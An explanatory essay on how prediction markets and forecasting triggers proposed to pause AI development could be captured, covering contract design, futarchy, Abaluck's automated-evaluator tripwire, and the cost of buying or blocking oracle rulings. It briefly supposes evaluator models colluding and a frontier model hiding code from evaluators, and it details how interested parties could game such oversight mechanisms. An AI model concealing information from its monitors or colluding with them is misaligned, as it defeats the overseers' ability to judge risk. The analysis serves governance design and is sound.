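# Oracle capture in prediction markets used to steer AI development

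## How a market can make a decision, and who says what happened

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A contract's price moves with what traders believe, so it can serve as a rough probability. Some people propose using these markets, or forecasts that resemble them, to help decide when AI development must slow, stop or resume.

Any such market needs an oracle, a source that supplies the official answer about what happened. The oracle may be a data feed, a company, a court, a panel or a vote. Oracle capture means gaining enough influence over the oracle to get the answer one wants, regardless of the facts. In an ordinary betting market, whoever captures the oracle can win other people's bets. If the answer also determines whether a company may continue training a model, the company has an outside stake, meaning something to gain from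 the ruling apart from any bet it holds. That stake may be far larger than the bet.

### The contract, its price and its resolution

The basic contract pays out according to the answer to a yes/no question. *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2007), derives it from a bank that sells a pair of slips for $1, "Pays $1 if D" and "Pays $1 if not D", where D is a Democratic victory in the 2008 US presidential election. The bank bears no risk because exactly one slip will pay $1. Whoever buys the pair can sell either slip. Someone who pays 70 cents for the first slip acts as if the Democrats' chance of winning were at least 70%, and a market price of 70 cents represents a rough consensus among the people who could have traded.

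Traders can profit by correcting a wrong price, which keeps the price near what they believe. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Prediction (Worth Testing)* (2022) gives an example from December 2021, when a share paying $1 if Donald Trump won the 2024 Republican nomination sold for 41 cents. A trader who put Trump's chance at 55% could expect to gain 14 cents on each share bought at that price, and enough such purchases would push the price up.

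This reading of the price is only approximate, because a share has two prices, the highest anyone offers to pay and the lowest anyone will accept. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) note in *SoK*, their survey of market designs, that the single figure on a trading site may be the midpoint between the two or the price of the last sale. The gap can be wide in a market with few traders. A rule that starts some action "at 30 cents" therefore has to specify which price counts and how long it must stay at that level.

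Resolution is the official ruling on which outcome occurred. It determines who gets paid, and the payment process does not check whether the ruling is correct. Hanson defines the final value of a betting contract by "some official final judgment about the fact in question". Likewise, in the formal model that Rahman and colleagues set out, a resolution function returns nothing until the scheduled time and one permanent outcome afterwards, and holders redeem their shares according to that outcome.

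Suppose a contract asks whether a certain AI model will pass a stated test by 30 June, and on 1 July it has plainly failed. "Yes" shares have fallen to 5 cents. A trader who can buy 100,000 of them at that price spends $5,000. The trader loses that money if the contract is correctly ruled "no", but receives $100,000 if it is wrongly ruled "yes". In the second case, people who correctly bought "no" shares at around 95 cents receive nothing. An operator that issues shares only in complete yes/no pairs, as Hanson's bank does, neither gains nor loses, because the losers' money pays the winners. An operator that trades against its customers from its own fund can lose up to the full amount of that fund.

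The 5-cent price in that example depends on the oracle as well as the test, because traders are betting on what the oracle will announce. While they trust the oracle, this is almost the same as betting on the event. If *q* is the chance that the event happened and *e* is the chance that the oracle errs in either direction, a "yes" share is worth roughly *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e* dollars. With *q* at 1% and *e* at 4%, the share is worth about 4.9 cents, and roughly four-fifths of that comes from the chance of a wrong ruling.

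### Who gives the ruling

The simplest oracle is the market's operator. Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, decides the outcomes of its own markets. An operator can also let an outside arbiter decide, and the Associated Press has experimented with writing US election results to the Ethereum blockchain, where market software could read them. A data feed suits quantities such as asset prices and sports scores. Several reporters submit a value and software takes the median or a similar statistic, so no person judges the final value.

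Other markets put the question to a vote. Holders of a governance token, a tradable crypto token that carries voting rights, deposit their tokens and vote in proportion to the number deposited. Voters who sided with the final result collect a reward, while the others get nothing or lose part of their deposit, a penalty called slashing. The weakness, according to Rahman and colleagues, is that this arrangement rewards agreement with the majority. It produces true rulings as long as each voter expects the others to vote for the truth, but a few large holders can upset that expectation by visibly voting for something else.

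Many systems settle outcomes in layers. An optimistic oracle accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it by putting up a bond, money they lose if the challenge fails. A dispute may then go to a vote of token holders, which is how Polymarket, a large crypto-based prediction market, has used the oracle service UMA. Some designs let an administrator overrule the vote. The last layer is the courts, which can compensate the losers but, as Rahman and colleagues observe, would not stop the wrong ruling. Compensation may be enough for bettors, but if a laboratory has used a false ruling to finish training a model, a later damages award does not undo the training.

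### Conditional markets and futarchy

A plain contract forecasts an event, but someone choosing between actions needs to know what would follow from each. Conditional markets are meant to provide this. Their bets stand only if a stated condition comes true, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. Hanson gives the example of a market on a Democratic victory in 2008 in which all trades are cancelled unless Hillary Clinton becomes the nominee. Traders lose nothing by misjudging the nomination, so they only have to think about the scenarios in which Clinton runs. A price of 60 cents can then be read as a 60% chance of victory if Clinton is nominated. The party could run the same market for each rival and compare the prices.

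The Tony Blair Institute's paper applies the device to a school board with $10 million to spend on literacy and three candidate programmes. The board opens one market per programme, each on whether test scores will rise by half a standard deviation if the board adopts that programme. After two months of trading, the board commits to the programme with the highest "yes" price and voids the other two markets. At the end of the school year, it measures the scores and pays out on the remaining market.

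Hanson calls government by this method futarchy. Hanson's short manifesto, *Futarchy*, sums it up in the slogan that people would vote on values but bet on beliefs. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, something like an enlarged GDP, and oversee its measurement afterward. For each proposal, one market estimates welfare if the proposal passes and another estimates welfare if it does not. Hanson writes these estimates as E[*W*|*N*] and E[*W*|*Q*], where *W* is welfare, *N* is the new policy and *Q* is the status quo. The proposal becomes law when the first estimate is clearly greater than the second.

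Anyone running such a system must first define "clearly" as a number. One set of conservative rules in the 2007 paper requires a price difference of at least twice the gap between buying and selling prices in both markets, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. The rules also charge $100,000 to submit a proposal and return ten times that sum if the proposal passes.

Hanson has also proposed a weaker version, in which the legislature still makes law and markets can only veto. A bill fails if the market estimate of welfare is clearly lower with the bill than without it. The 2007 paper contains a different veto, which guards against mistakes in the welfare measure itself. A second market estimates welfare as representatives will define it a year later, and a clearly bad estimate blocks a proposal that would pass under today's definition. Someone who captures a veto-only system can block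 a bill or prevent a veto, but cannot enact anything alone. If the bill would restrict AI development, however, blocking it may be all that an interested company wants.

These ideas have had small trials. The Ethereum Foundation (2014) described a version for blockchain organisations in which the option with the higher average price wins and the trades in the losing market are reversed. A decade later, Hanson reported in *Futarchy Details* that a crypto organisation called MetaDAO had been making key governance decisions this way for about a year. Experience with small organisations is weak evidence of how the method would work for a national decision on AI.

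Critics object that conditional prices can reflect correlation when the decision maker needs to know about causation. A coin experiment, designed by the blogger Dynomight and run by Bolton Bailey, shows the problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price at the close and voids the bets on the other. At the start, A is slightly more likely to land heads. But the organiser will reveal which kind of coin B is a day before the close, so traders know that B will be chosen only if it always lands heads, and they bid B well above A.

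In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts the result and says it arises when new information arrives after prices form but before someone decides. He proposes setting the time of the decision in advance or, where the timing is open, holding a new market at each step with "wait" as one of the options. This is demanding for AI policy, where new test results arrive continually and a government might act on any of them.

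One objection Hanson lists applies directly to decisions about catastrophic risk. Market prices leave out events that would destroy the market, because no one could collect on a bet about them. Hanson suggests adding to the welfare measure an estimate of the disasters a country risked but escaped. This would help, but the oracle would need far more discretion to estimate how close a country came to disaster than to count votes or read a stock price.

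### Price triggers and resolution triggers

A trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that starts an action such as a review or a pause. Triggers can depend on a market in two ways. A price trigger starts the action when a price passes a set level, before anyone knows how the event will turn out. Futarchy works this way, as does Hanson's example of a company whose charter requires the board to dismiss the chief executive if the stock is worth clearly more without that person. A resolution trigger starts the action only when the oracle rules. For example, training might have to stop once the oracle declares that a model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of AI ability at which extra limits apply.

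Under a resolution trigger, the oracle's ruling alone determines the decision, so the mechanism would work without any betting. The market adds a forecast before the ruling and bettors with money at stake. Some of them will pay to dispute a false ruling, and others who would profit from a false ruling have a reason to pay for it.

With a price trigger, the oracle reports only after the action, so capturing it can help sway the decision only if traders expect the capture. Hanson considers this threat remote. To bias a futarchy decision, he argues, a corrupt measurer would have to commit to distorting the welfare figure if the decision went one way and leaving it alone if it went the other. The measurer would also need a lot of money, or a way to convince wealthy traders of the plan without alerting the authorities. The argument is sound for a comparison of two conditional prices, because a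 distortion that affects both equally cancels out.

It does not carry over to a trigger that depends on one price. If traders come to expect that a panel will never rule against a particular laboratory, the contract on that laboratory crossing the threshold will trade near zero however dangerous its model is, and the price will never reach the level that starts a review. A laboratory with a reputation for having the panel on its side can therefore avoid review without placing a bet or paying a bribe while the market is open.

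### Where an interested party can press

Four parts of the system are open to pressure: the wording of the contract, the source data, the body that rules, and the price.

The first step is wording the contract, which can cause disputes even when everyone is honest. In 2014, people who had bet on the colour of the sports drink poured over the winning Super Bowl coach disagreed about the result because he was drenched twice, in different colours. Rahman and colleagues also cite a market on whether an American strike had destroyed an Iranian nuclear facility. The two governments gave different accounts, and no neutral party could enter the site. A contract about a model held inside a private company could easily have the same problem. Some platforms, including Polymarket, publish clarifying notes during trading, so whoever writes the notes can change the question after people have bet on it.

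An interested party can also leave the oracle alone and manipulate what it measures. A feed may accurately report a price that someone has pushed up for a few minutes, or an examination score that someone has inflated. Traders could also change the event itself. In the school example from the Tony Blair Institute's paper, traders who had bet against higher scores could bribe a teacher to teach badly, and the ruling would be accurate even though the bet had caused the harm.

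Pressure on the body that rules on the outcome is oracle capture in the strict sense. It includes bribing or threatening a panel member, buying enough tokens to carry a vote, and getting a friendly administrator appointed. The party applying the pressure need not hold any contracts. Rahman and colleagues warn that token votes can fail when an attacker stands to gain more outside the market than the voting system can take away, which is the situation a large outside stake creates.

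Price manipulation is trading to move the price away from what traders believe, without interfering with the resolution. It directly threatens price triggers, and the refunds in conditional markets may make it cheaper. Hanson replies that other traders profit by correcting a distorted price. But *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which managers made decisions informed by a market, and the mere suspicion of manipulation led them to neglect the information in prices and choose worse policies, even when no one was manipulating anything. Under a resolution trigger, a false price cannot by itself start or stop anything unless the price also serves as the oracle. Some designs come close to this by declaring a winner once its shares have traded above 99 cents for long enough, so a manipulator who can hold the price there captures the oracle by trading.

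Insider trading differs from both because it tends to make the price more accurate and doesn't change the ruling. An employee who buys "yes" shares after seeing a model's test results may be breaking a duty to an employer, but the purchase moves the price towards the truth. Hanson would let people with inside information about a decision trade, partly to correct the selection problem in conditional prices, though company insiders in the example of the dismissed chief executive must trade under their own names. Insiders do not always trade. In October 2024 Polymarket ran a market on whom an HBO documentary would identify as Bitcoin's inventor. It drew $44 million in trades without any obvious sign of trading by the film's makers, whose director had advised the team to stay out. If the employee with the test results alters them before they reach the oracle, the offence is no longer insider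 trading, because an honest oracle will then issue a false ruling and a resolution trigger will act on it.

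## Deciding what the market would control: the proposals for AI

Proposals to steer AI development with forecasts differ in how much control they would give the forecasts. A market might be only advisory, leaving officials and companies free to ignore it. A forecast above a set level might instead require a regulator to open a review, or it might automatically stop training. Under full futarchy, market estimates would determine policy. An interested party would gain most from a false forecast when no person has to approve the resulting action.

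No government or AI laboratory has bound itself to act on a market's price or resolution. The most detailed plans come from economists, and current prediction markets on AI have no official role.

### Markets that give advice

In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh (2026) ask AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropic donors to fund markets on AI's economic effects. The main contracts would forecast employment and wages in particular occupations one, two and five years ahead. The oracle would in effect be the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes annual figures for about 830 occupations. A student choosing a degree or an official designing a retraining programme could consult the prices, but nobody would be required to act on them.

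They also want contracts on AI capabilities, such as scores on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. If traders expected capabilities to rise quickly but employment to change slowly, the two sets of prices together would show that they expected businesses to adopt AI slowly.

Such markets are hard to start. When there are few traders, prices are noisy and large orders move them, which keeps other traders away. Long contracts also tie up money. At 4% interest, a dollar guaranteed in five years is worth about 82 cents today, so traders need a large expected profit to make a five-year contract worthwhile.

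Fradkin and colleagues would solve this with sponsorship. A sponsor pays traders to post orders that narrow the gap between buying and selling prices or allow larger trades. The traders still risk their own capital. Fradkin and colleagues consider AI laboratories natural sponsors because they have the budget and strong reasons to want the information. How much sponsorship a market needs is an open question. A smaller plan, posted on an online forum, sought $55,000 to reward traders in ten AI markets on Polymarket, at $30 a day per market for six months. Its author traded there and disclosed that the rewards could bring personal profit.

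A sponsor of this kind can choose which questions to fund and may influence their wording, though it doesn't set the price or make the ruling. This influence matters little for a contract on the number of bookkeepers, but it matters more for one on whether the sponsor's own model has crossed a capability threshold, because the sponsor is then helping to write a question whose answer could restrict it.

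Fradkin and colleagues set four tests for a good contract:

- **Verifiability:** anyone can check the result objectively.
- **Stability:** the data will keep appearing, measured in the same way, for the life of the contract.
- **Robustness to gaming:** the quantity is too large for a trader to move.
- **Attention:** enough people care to trade.

National employment in a large occupation meets the first three criteria. A test result from inside an AI company does badly on stability, because the company may stop publishing it, and on gaming, because a few employees may be able to change it. A regulator would learn the most about a training run from contracts on such results, but these weaknesses make them among the hardest to make safe.

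Existing AI markets are modest. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) counts dozens of them, with $25 million in volume on which laboratories would have the top models on certain dates. It argues that they aren't good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI, for instance, depends on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. In August 2026 the publisher PYMNTS and the trading platform Crypto.com announced a regulated market on AI's effects on people and businesses (Webster, *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*, 2026).

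There are also markets on whether a laboratory will pause. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract pays out if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, "for safety reasons". The official sources for the ruling are those four companies and *The New York Times*. A company that stopped a training run and blamed the cost could help produce a "no". Kalshi may also open a review of the outcome at its sole discretion. These terms are tolerable for a small bet, but a regulator could not safely base a decision on them.

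### Abaluck's tripwire

The economist Jason Abaluck gives the fullest plan for a binding trigger in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026). He proposes that AI systems do most of the forecasting. A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting models, called evaluators, each with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory.

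The evaluators would independently estimate the chance of specified dangerous events if current or planned research continued. They might estimate the chance of a biological disaster following a model's release, with separate figures for the next one, three, six and twelve months. They might also estimate the chance of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. A dashboard would show how the probabilities changed, and a rule fixed in advance would combine them into one figure, perhaps by taking the highest.

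When the figure passed a set level, regulators would step in. Abaluck thinks the most natural response would be to pause further frontier development and then have people carry out an extensive audit. Work could resume once the forecast chance of disaster *if work resumed* had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. Laboratories above a certain size or capability would need authorisation for any training run or release whose forecast risk exceeded the limit. The plan could therefore involve forced review or an automatic pause, depending on how much discretion the law leaves to the regulator.

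Abaluck leaves the limit open. He writes that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action, but that even a modest risk might justify a shutdown. The forecasts also show only that some action is needed. Choosing one would require further forecasts of how each remedy changes the risk, which depend heavily on the remedy's details.

The evaluators would use market prices as one input, drawing on public markets on related questions. Laboratories could also run internal markets, giving employees money that they had to use for trading. An evaluator that can see a training run does not have to accept a distorted public price, but this arrangement shifts the pressure from the traders to the evaluators and whoever selects them.

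Abaluck anticipates some of this. To make collusion harder, the agency would use evaluator models from different developers and would not tell laboratories which ones. The models would run on secure machines without outside network access and release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. A laboratory that deliberately hid information could lose its authorisation to train models, and the people responsible could face criminal charges. Abaluck concedes that nobody can entirely prevent a frontier model from hiding code from the evaluators.

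Whether AI systems forecast well enough is uncertain. Using ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting, Abaluck finds that the best recent models are about as accurate as the median of public forecasts but less accurate than superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction. The human forecasts all come from one set of questions in July 2024, so the comparison with models from 2025 and 2026 relies on an adjustment for question difficulty. Success on these ordinary questions is also weak evidence that a model can forecast unprecedented disasters. The plan therefore requires validation before use and adds less frequent forecasts by superforecasters until the models catch up.

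Each forecast would need terms as exact as those of a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. Abaluck offers a template with five parts and fills it in for a future OpenAI model:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives the public general access to GPT-7 through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards |
| Outcome and severity | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people |
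| Deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| Scope | Deaths anywhere in the world |
| Causal role of the model | Access to GPT-7 is a necessary cause or a substantial contributing factor |

The deadline and the scope leave little room for argument, but the condition leaves more because "enhanced safeguards" include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, checking the identity of customers who ask high-risk biology questions, and offering tiered access. If OpenAI introduced a weak version of each, someone would have to decide whether the condition still held.

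The causal role is even harder to establish. Fradkin and colleagues reject a contract on whether AI will have "caused" a rise in breakfast cereal sales, because nobody can observe causation. Investigators could learn more about the cause of a single attack, for example from chat logs, but OpenAI would hold many of those logs and would have a strong incentive to dispute a finding of causation.

Under this plan, a pause would begin before anyone ruled on the disaster. Rulings on smaller events, such as release dates and benchmark scores, would matter sooner because they would be used to test the evaluators. If a laboratory could influence those rulings, it could make a lenient evaluator look accurate and a strict one look unreliable, and the agency might then trust the wrong one.

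### Pauses without markets, and full futarchy

An older forum proposal for a conditional pause does not use a market. Development would stop when a model reached a stated level on standard tests, for example by completing, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and keep running independently. It would resume once the developer showed that the risk would not arise. The proposal's author expected wider support for this than for an immediate halt, because no one would have to give up anything they are already doing.

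The author also admitted that a conditional rule has more parts to manipulate than a flat ban, but did not expect the leading companies to exploit them soon, because they seemed to care at least somewhat about safety. Their apparent concern is weak protection for a rule meant to last as commercial stakes grow. Adding a market to such a rule would produce a resolution trigger.

Futarchy would go further. The May 2026 interview *Robin Hanson on Prediction Markets, Gambling, and the Future of Forecasting* (Jaffee, Puccini and Hanson, 2026) discusses Hanson's long-term hope that "decision markets" will help guide companies, governments and individuals. Neither Abaluck nor Fradkin and colleagues ask for markets to take over AI policy.

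### What laboratories have promised instead

The nearest existing commitments depend on AI capabilities rather than market prices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by an organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that company policies include promises to halt development if worrying capabilities appear before suitable protections are in place.

Institutions have mostly not relied on crowd forecasts, even when they had the chance. Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts all tried internal prediction markets, but Asterisk describes every trial as small. The forecasting site Metaculus has experimented with conditional questions about policies, but decision makers have not used them.

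Two plans from late 2026 would create decisions that might be tied to a trigger, although neither proposes using markets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets out principles for legislation on frontier laboratories (Amodei, 2026). He would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his five principles, which include placing evaluators inside laboratories with employee-level access and setting a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A forecast could inform the length of the wait, and the evaluators could supply some of the facts.

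The other plan, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that laboratories would agree on these limits and would need safeguards in place before each step up. The suggested metric is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which a laboratory might be able to game. A market could forecast when a model will reach the next limit, but somebody would still have to judge the safeguards.

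### The case for markets

The first attraction of these proposals is speed. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warns that Congress can take several years to act, during which AI may go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses. A trigger lets legislators settle the response before an emergency, and market prices can change within minutes of news. In June 2025, many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect of American strikes on Iran's nuclear programme. According to Asterisk, prediction market prices implied a 58% chance of strikes that week, and it later emerged that the bombers were already on their way.

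Forecasts can also move before a danger appears in tests, because forecasters can draw on early signs such as a planned training run or a sudden improvement in research tools. A capability threshold, by contrast, works only if somebody measures the right capability in time. Abaluck argues that the measured abilities may be poor indicators of danger, or may appear only after other, unmeasured abilities have changed in a dangerous way.

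The record of public markets supports the first claim better than the second. Asterisk finds them useful for following risks already in the news but finds no evidence that they detect new ones. A week before the Omicron variant hit, Kalshi's market gave a 3% chance that weekly COVID-19 cases in Germany would exceed 35,000, and they did. Kalshi's pandemic markets averaged only $8,000 in trades, and a contract on an obscure laboratory hazard could easily attract as little. Higher trading volume was associated with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days.

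The forum post *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* suggests that markets could keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside AI laboratories, because employees could profit by trading on private information. A worried engineer who would never approach a journalist might still buy a few shares, and a regulator could notice the change in price. The post also acknowledges that some of this information may be dangerous to release.

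Current rules work against trading by insiders. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a listing of Kalshi's pause market, showed a 13% chance of a pause before 2027. Its rules barred employees of the source organisations and anyone else with material non-public information from trading, so the people best placed to know could not lawfully influence that estimate. Internal markets would let them trade, but their employer would run the market and might learn who was betting that something would go wrong. Abaluck's evaluators depend less on anyone's willingness to speak up, provided the records they read are complete.

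A forced review would keep much of the advantage in speed and foresight, and a false alarm would lead to an investigation rather than stop a training run. A forced review would give less protection if someone pushed the forecast down, because no review would begin.

### When a pause prevents the event

A plain contract on a disaster is a bad trigger for a pause, because a successful pause prevents the disaster that traders were forecasting. Suppose traders put the chance of disaster at 12% if development continues and 1% if it stops, and a regulator will order a pause whenever a contract that pays $1 in a disaster reaches 10 cents. If traders expect no pause, the contract is worth 12 cents, which triggers one. If they expect a pause, it is worth 1 cent, which is too low to trigger it.

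The price can settle only near 10 cents, with traders unsure whether there will be a pause. The contract is worth 12 cents without a pause and 1 cent with one, so traders must put the chance of a pause at about 18% (82% of 12 cents plus 18% of 1 cent is roughly 10 cents). If the danger without a pause were 30%, the price would still settle near 10 cents, but a pause would be more likely. The regulator would learn little about how serious the danger was, and a small trade could change its decision.

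The contract therefore has to be conditional, so that bets stand only if development continues. Its price should then be about 12 cents whether or not traders expect a pause. The same reasoning explains Abaluck's rule for ending a pause. An unconditional forecast would fall as soon as training stopped, and a regulator following it would let work restart before anyone had fixed the problem.

Refunding bets when development pauses also distorts traders' incentives. A trader who knows the chance is 12% when the conditional price is 8 cents expects to make 4 cents per share if development continues and nothing if a pause cancels the bets. The trader therefore has a reason to stop buying before the price reaches the 10-cent threshold, so the market may never trigger a pause. Someone who wants a pause can bid the price past 10 cents, knowing that the pause will bring a refund. Reviewing the risk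 while development continued would avoid the problem, because the bets would stand. Using evaluators with no money at stake would also avoid it.

A contract on the pause itself can become self-fulfilling. On 10 October 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that Anthropic would pause AI training by the end of the month at 40%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026). If a regulator ordered a pause whenever the price of such a contract passed 50%, buyers could win their bets by pushing the price above that threshold, provided a compulsory pause counted. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues more broadly that market prices can help to coordinate events as well as reflect them.

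### Bets that nobody can collect

A conditional contract still cannot price human extinction because, as Hanson notes, nobody could collect. A share that pays $1 if humanity survives pays out in every future where its owner can spend the money. Traders would push the price of extinction towards zero whatever they believed, so a pause triggered by that price would never start.

Lesser catastrophes leave survivors but may still distort prices. An exchange could close or have its funds seized by a government. *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?* lists extinction, expropriation and strange interest rates among the problems designers of such markets would have to solve.

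The usual answer is to trade on stand-in events, which happen sooner and leave people able to settle their bets. Abaluck suggests security incidents short of disaster, signs that a model can copy itself without help, and tests of whether it can persuade people to take costly actions. Another candidate is how much a model can speed up AI training. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made the training of a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. Evaluators could try to forecast the result of repeating the test with larger models, as an early sign of recursive self-improvement.

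For very distant questions, *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for collective forecasting of a "singularity crisis", recommends periodic interim resolutions. It would also use peer prediction, a family of methods that compare participants' answers with one another to reward honest reports when no objective answer is available. This would let forecasters earn money before 2050. Like token votes, however, peer prediction is vulnerable to collusion, since participants who agree on a false answer in advance may be able to collect the rewards.

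Stand-ins make it possible to settle a contract, but they do so by moving part of the judgement outside the market. Even if traders forecast a 50-fold gain in training speed perfectly, someone still has to decide how much that gain raises the chance of catastrophe. A laboratory that wants to avoid a pause can lobby over that decision before trading begins. If it also runs the test, it can influence the result.

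## Estimating what a wrong ruling is worth and what it costs to buy

A company that can influence a ruling still has to decide whether the result is worth the cost. In *STAKESURE*, a study of blockchain security, Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) compare the least an attacker must lose to corrupt a system with the most the attacker can gain. If the loss is greater, an attacker interested only in money has no reason to try. Other researchers have used the same comparison for oracles that settle questions by token vote.

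### The basic test

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, turn this comparison into a formula for token votes. Let π be the gain from a false ruling and *W* the total value of the tokens that voters deposit on the question. The corruption threshold, α, is the share of voting weight needed to decide the result. An attacker then needs deposited tokens worth at least α*W*. If a reviewer later confiscates every token that backed the false answer, the attacker loses at least that amount. The attack cannot make a profit as long as α*W* is at least π, which gives the requirement

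*W* ≥ π/α.

Suppose a false ruling is worth $10 million and 65% of the voting weight decides the result. For an attacker to have at least $10 million at risk, deposits must total at least $10 million ÷ 0.65, or about $15.4 million. With a 50% threshold, they would have to total at least $20 million, because the attacker would put a smaller share of them at risk.

A voter may use one deposit to back answers in several markets, but a reviewer can confiscate it only once. Liu and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They assign each voter a share of every market's requirement, and a voter's shares must not add up to more than the deposit. A voter with a $1 million deposit could alone support either of two markets that each need $600,000, but not both. This condition matters for AI because one training run could lead to disputes over several capability thresholds in the same week.

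The proof assumes that someone appeals every false ruling and that the reviewer always punishes the right voters. If the chance of punishment is only *s*, the attacker's expected loss falls to *s*α*W* and the deposits must rise to π/(*s*α). In the $10 million example, a 50% chance of punishment doubles the requirement to about $30.8 million.

### How Polymarket's disputed markets measure up

Liu and colleagues applied the test to 3,029 Polymarket markets in which someone disputed the proposed answer before June 2026. They used each market's open interest, the total value of bets awaiting resolution, as π. They set α at 0.65 to match the threshold of UMA, the oracle service that held the votes, and valued the voters' deposits at the token's market price at the time.

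Twenty-four markets had to be excluded because the possible gain exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote. They make up only 0.8% of the total, but they are the markets where an attacker had the most to gain relative to the deposits.

Open interest is a sensible ceiling on what an attacker can win inside the market. Rahman and colleagues explain that a prediction market holds enough money from the start to cover every outcome. The attacker's profit is somewhat lower than their winnings because they have to pay for the shares. The ceiling is too low if the attacker has also bet on the ruling elsewhere, for example on another exchange that copies the result.

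The same market can become less secure when the token price falls. Liu and colleagues tested hypothetical markets of $1 million to $5 million against UMA's past deposits. A $5 million market needs about $7.7 million in deposits, and on some dates UMA's voters had deposited less than that. The dollar value of their deposits fell after 2025.

The other 3,005 markets may not have been safe either, because the calculation assumes that a second body can review the vote and confiscate deposits. Liu and colleagues propose such a body, but UMA does not have one. For those markets, the calculation shows only that the voters held enough tokens for confiscation to be an effective penalty.

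### Adding the outside stake

If *E* is the attacker's outside stake, the requirement becomes

*W* ≥ (π + *E*)/α.

In the model, π can include any gain from a false ruling, but measuring it by open interest leaves out *E*. An older account of UMA's security, in Nethermind's *UMA Protocol*, has the same gap. In that account, 51% of the tokens should cost more than the profit from corruption, measured by the collateral in UMA's financial contracts.

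The omission is tolerable for most bets, but not when the ruling decides whether a company may keep training. Suppose the bets are worth $10 million and avoiding a pause is worth $500 million to the company. The deposits would have to reach about $785 million, 51 times the earlier figure.

Limiting the size of bets would hardly help protect a small market, because the requirement would be $769 million even with no bets at all. Monitoring for suspicious trades might also miss the attacker, who does not need to trade. Software can read open interest from a market's records, but not what a pause would cost a company. A regulator would have to estimate that cost, partly from information supplied by companies with a reason to understate it.

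If training can continue until the oracle rules, a company may only need to delay the ruling rather than buy a false one. Under UMA's rules, as described by Polymarket Guide, an answer needs at least 5 million tokens and more than 65% of the staked tokens behind it, so a group with 35% can block any answer it opposes. If the delay is worth $500 million, total deposits would have to be about $1.4 billion to make blocking unprofitable, even if a reviewer could confiscate the blockers' tokens. Raising the 65% threshold makes a false ruling harder to buy but makes blocking cheaper.

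### Who might pay, and for which ruling

A laboratory facing a pause would want a ruling that its model had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's IPO prospectus as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, and writes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A rule against such research would therefore threaten more than the next product release.

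A laboratory's stake in a ruling depends heavily on whether its competitors must stop too. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said it made no sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. A laboratory has more reason to fight a ruling that would stop it alone, because an industry-wide pause would delay every laboratory but might leave their relative positions much the same.

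Rivals might also pay for a false ruling that a competitor had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with others. If customers respond that quickly, a rival could gain sales from even a short pause by the competitor. A rival that learned of a coming ruling early could also offer replacement contracts to the competitor's customers.

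Investors in a laboratory would usually want a ruling that lets training continue. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Losing 1% of that increase would cost Amazon about $505 million on paper. Investors who had bet against the laboratory's shares would want the opposite ruling.

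Suppliers of chips and data centres also have an interest in continued training. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Signed contracts may protect suppliers during a short pause, and if only one laboratory stops, its competitors may buy the spare capacity. An industry-wide pause would be a greater threat because it could reduce future orders from every laboratory.

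Campaigners for a pause might pay for a ruling that a threshold had been crossed, and their stake does not appear in company accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who shares that estimate and thinks a pause would reduce the danger could value a pause at more than they could afford to pay. Their budget is therefore a better guide to what they might spend on a wrong ruling than the value they place on a pause.

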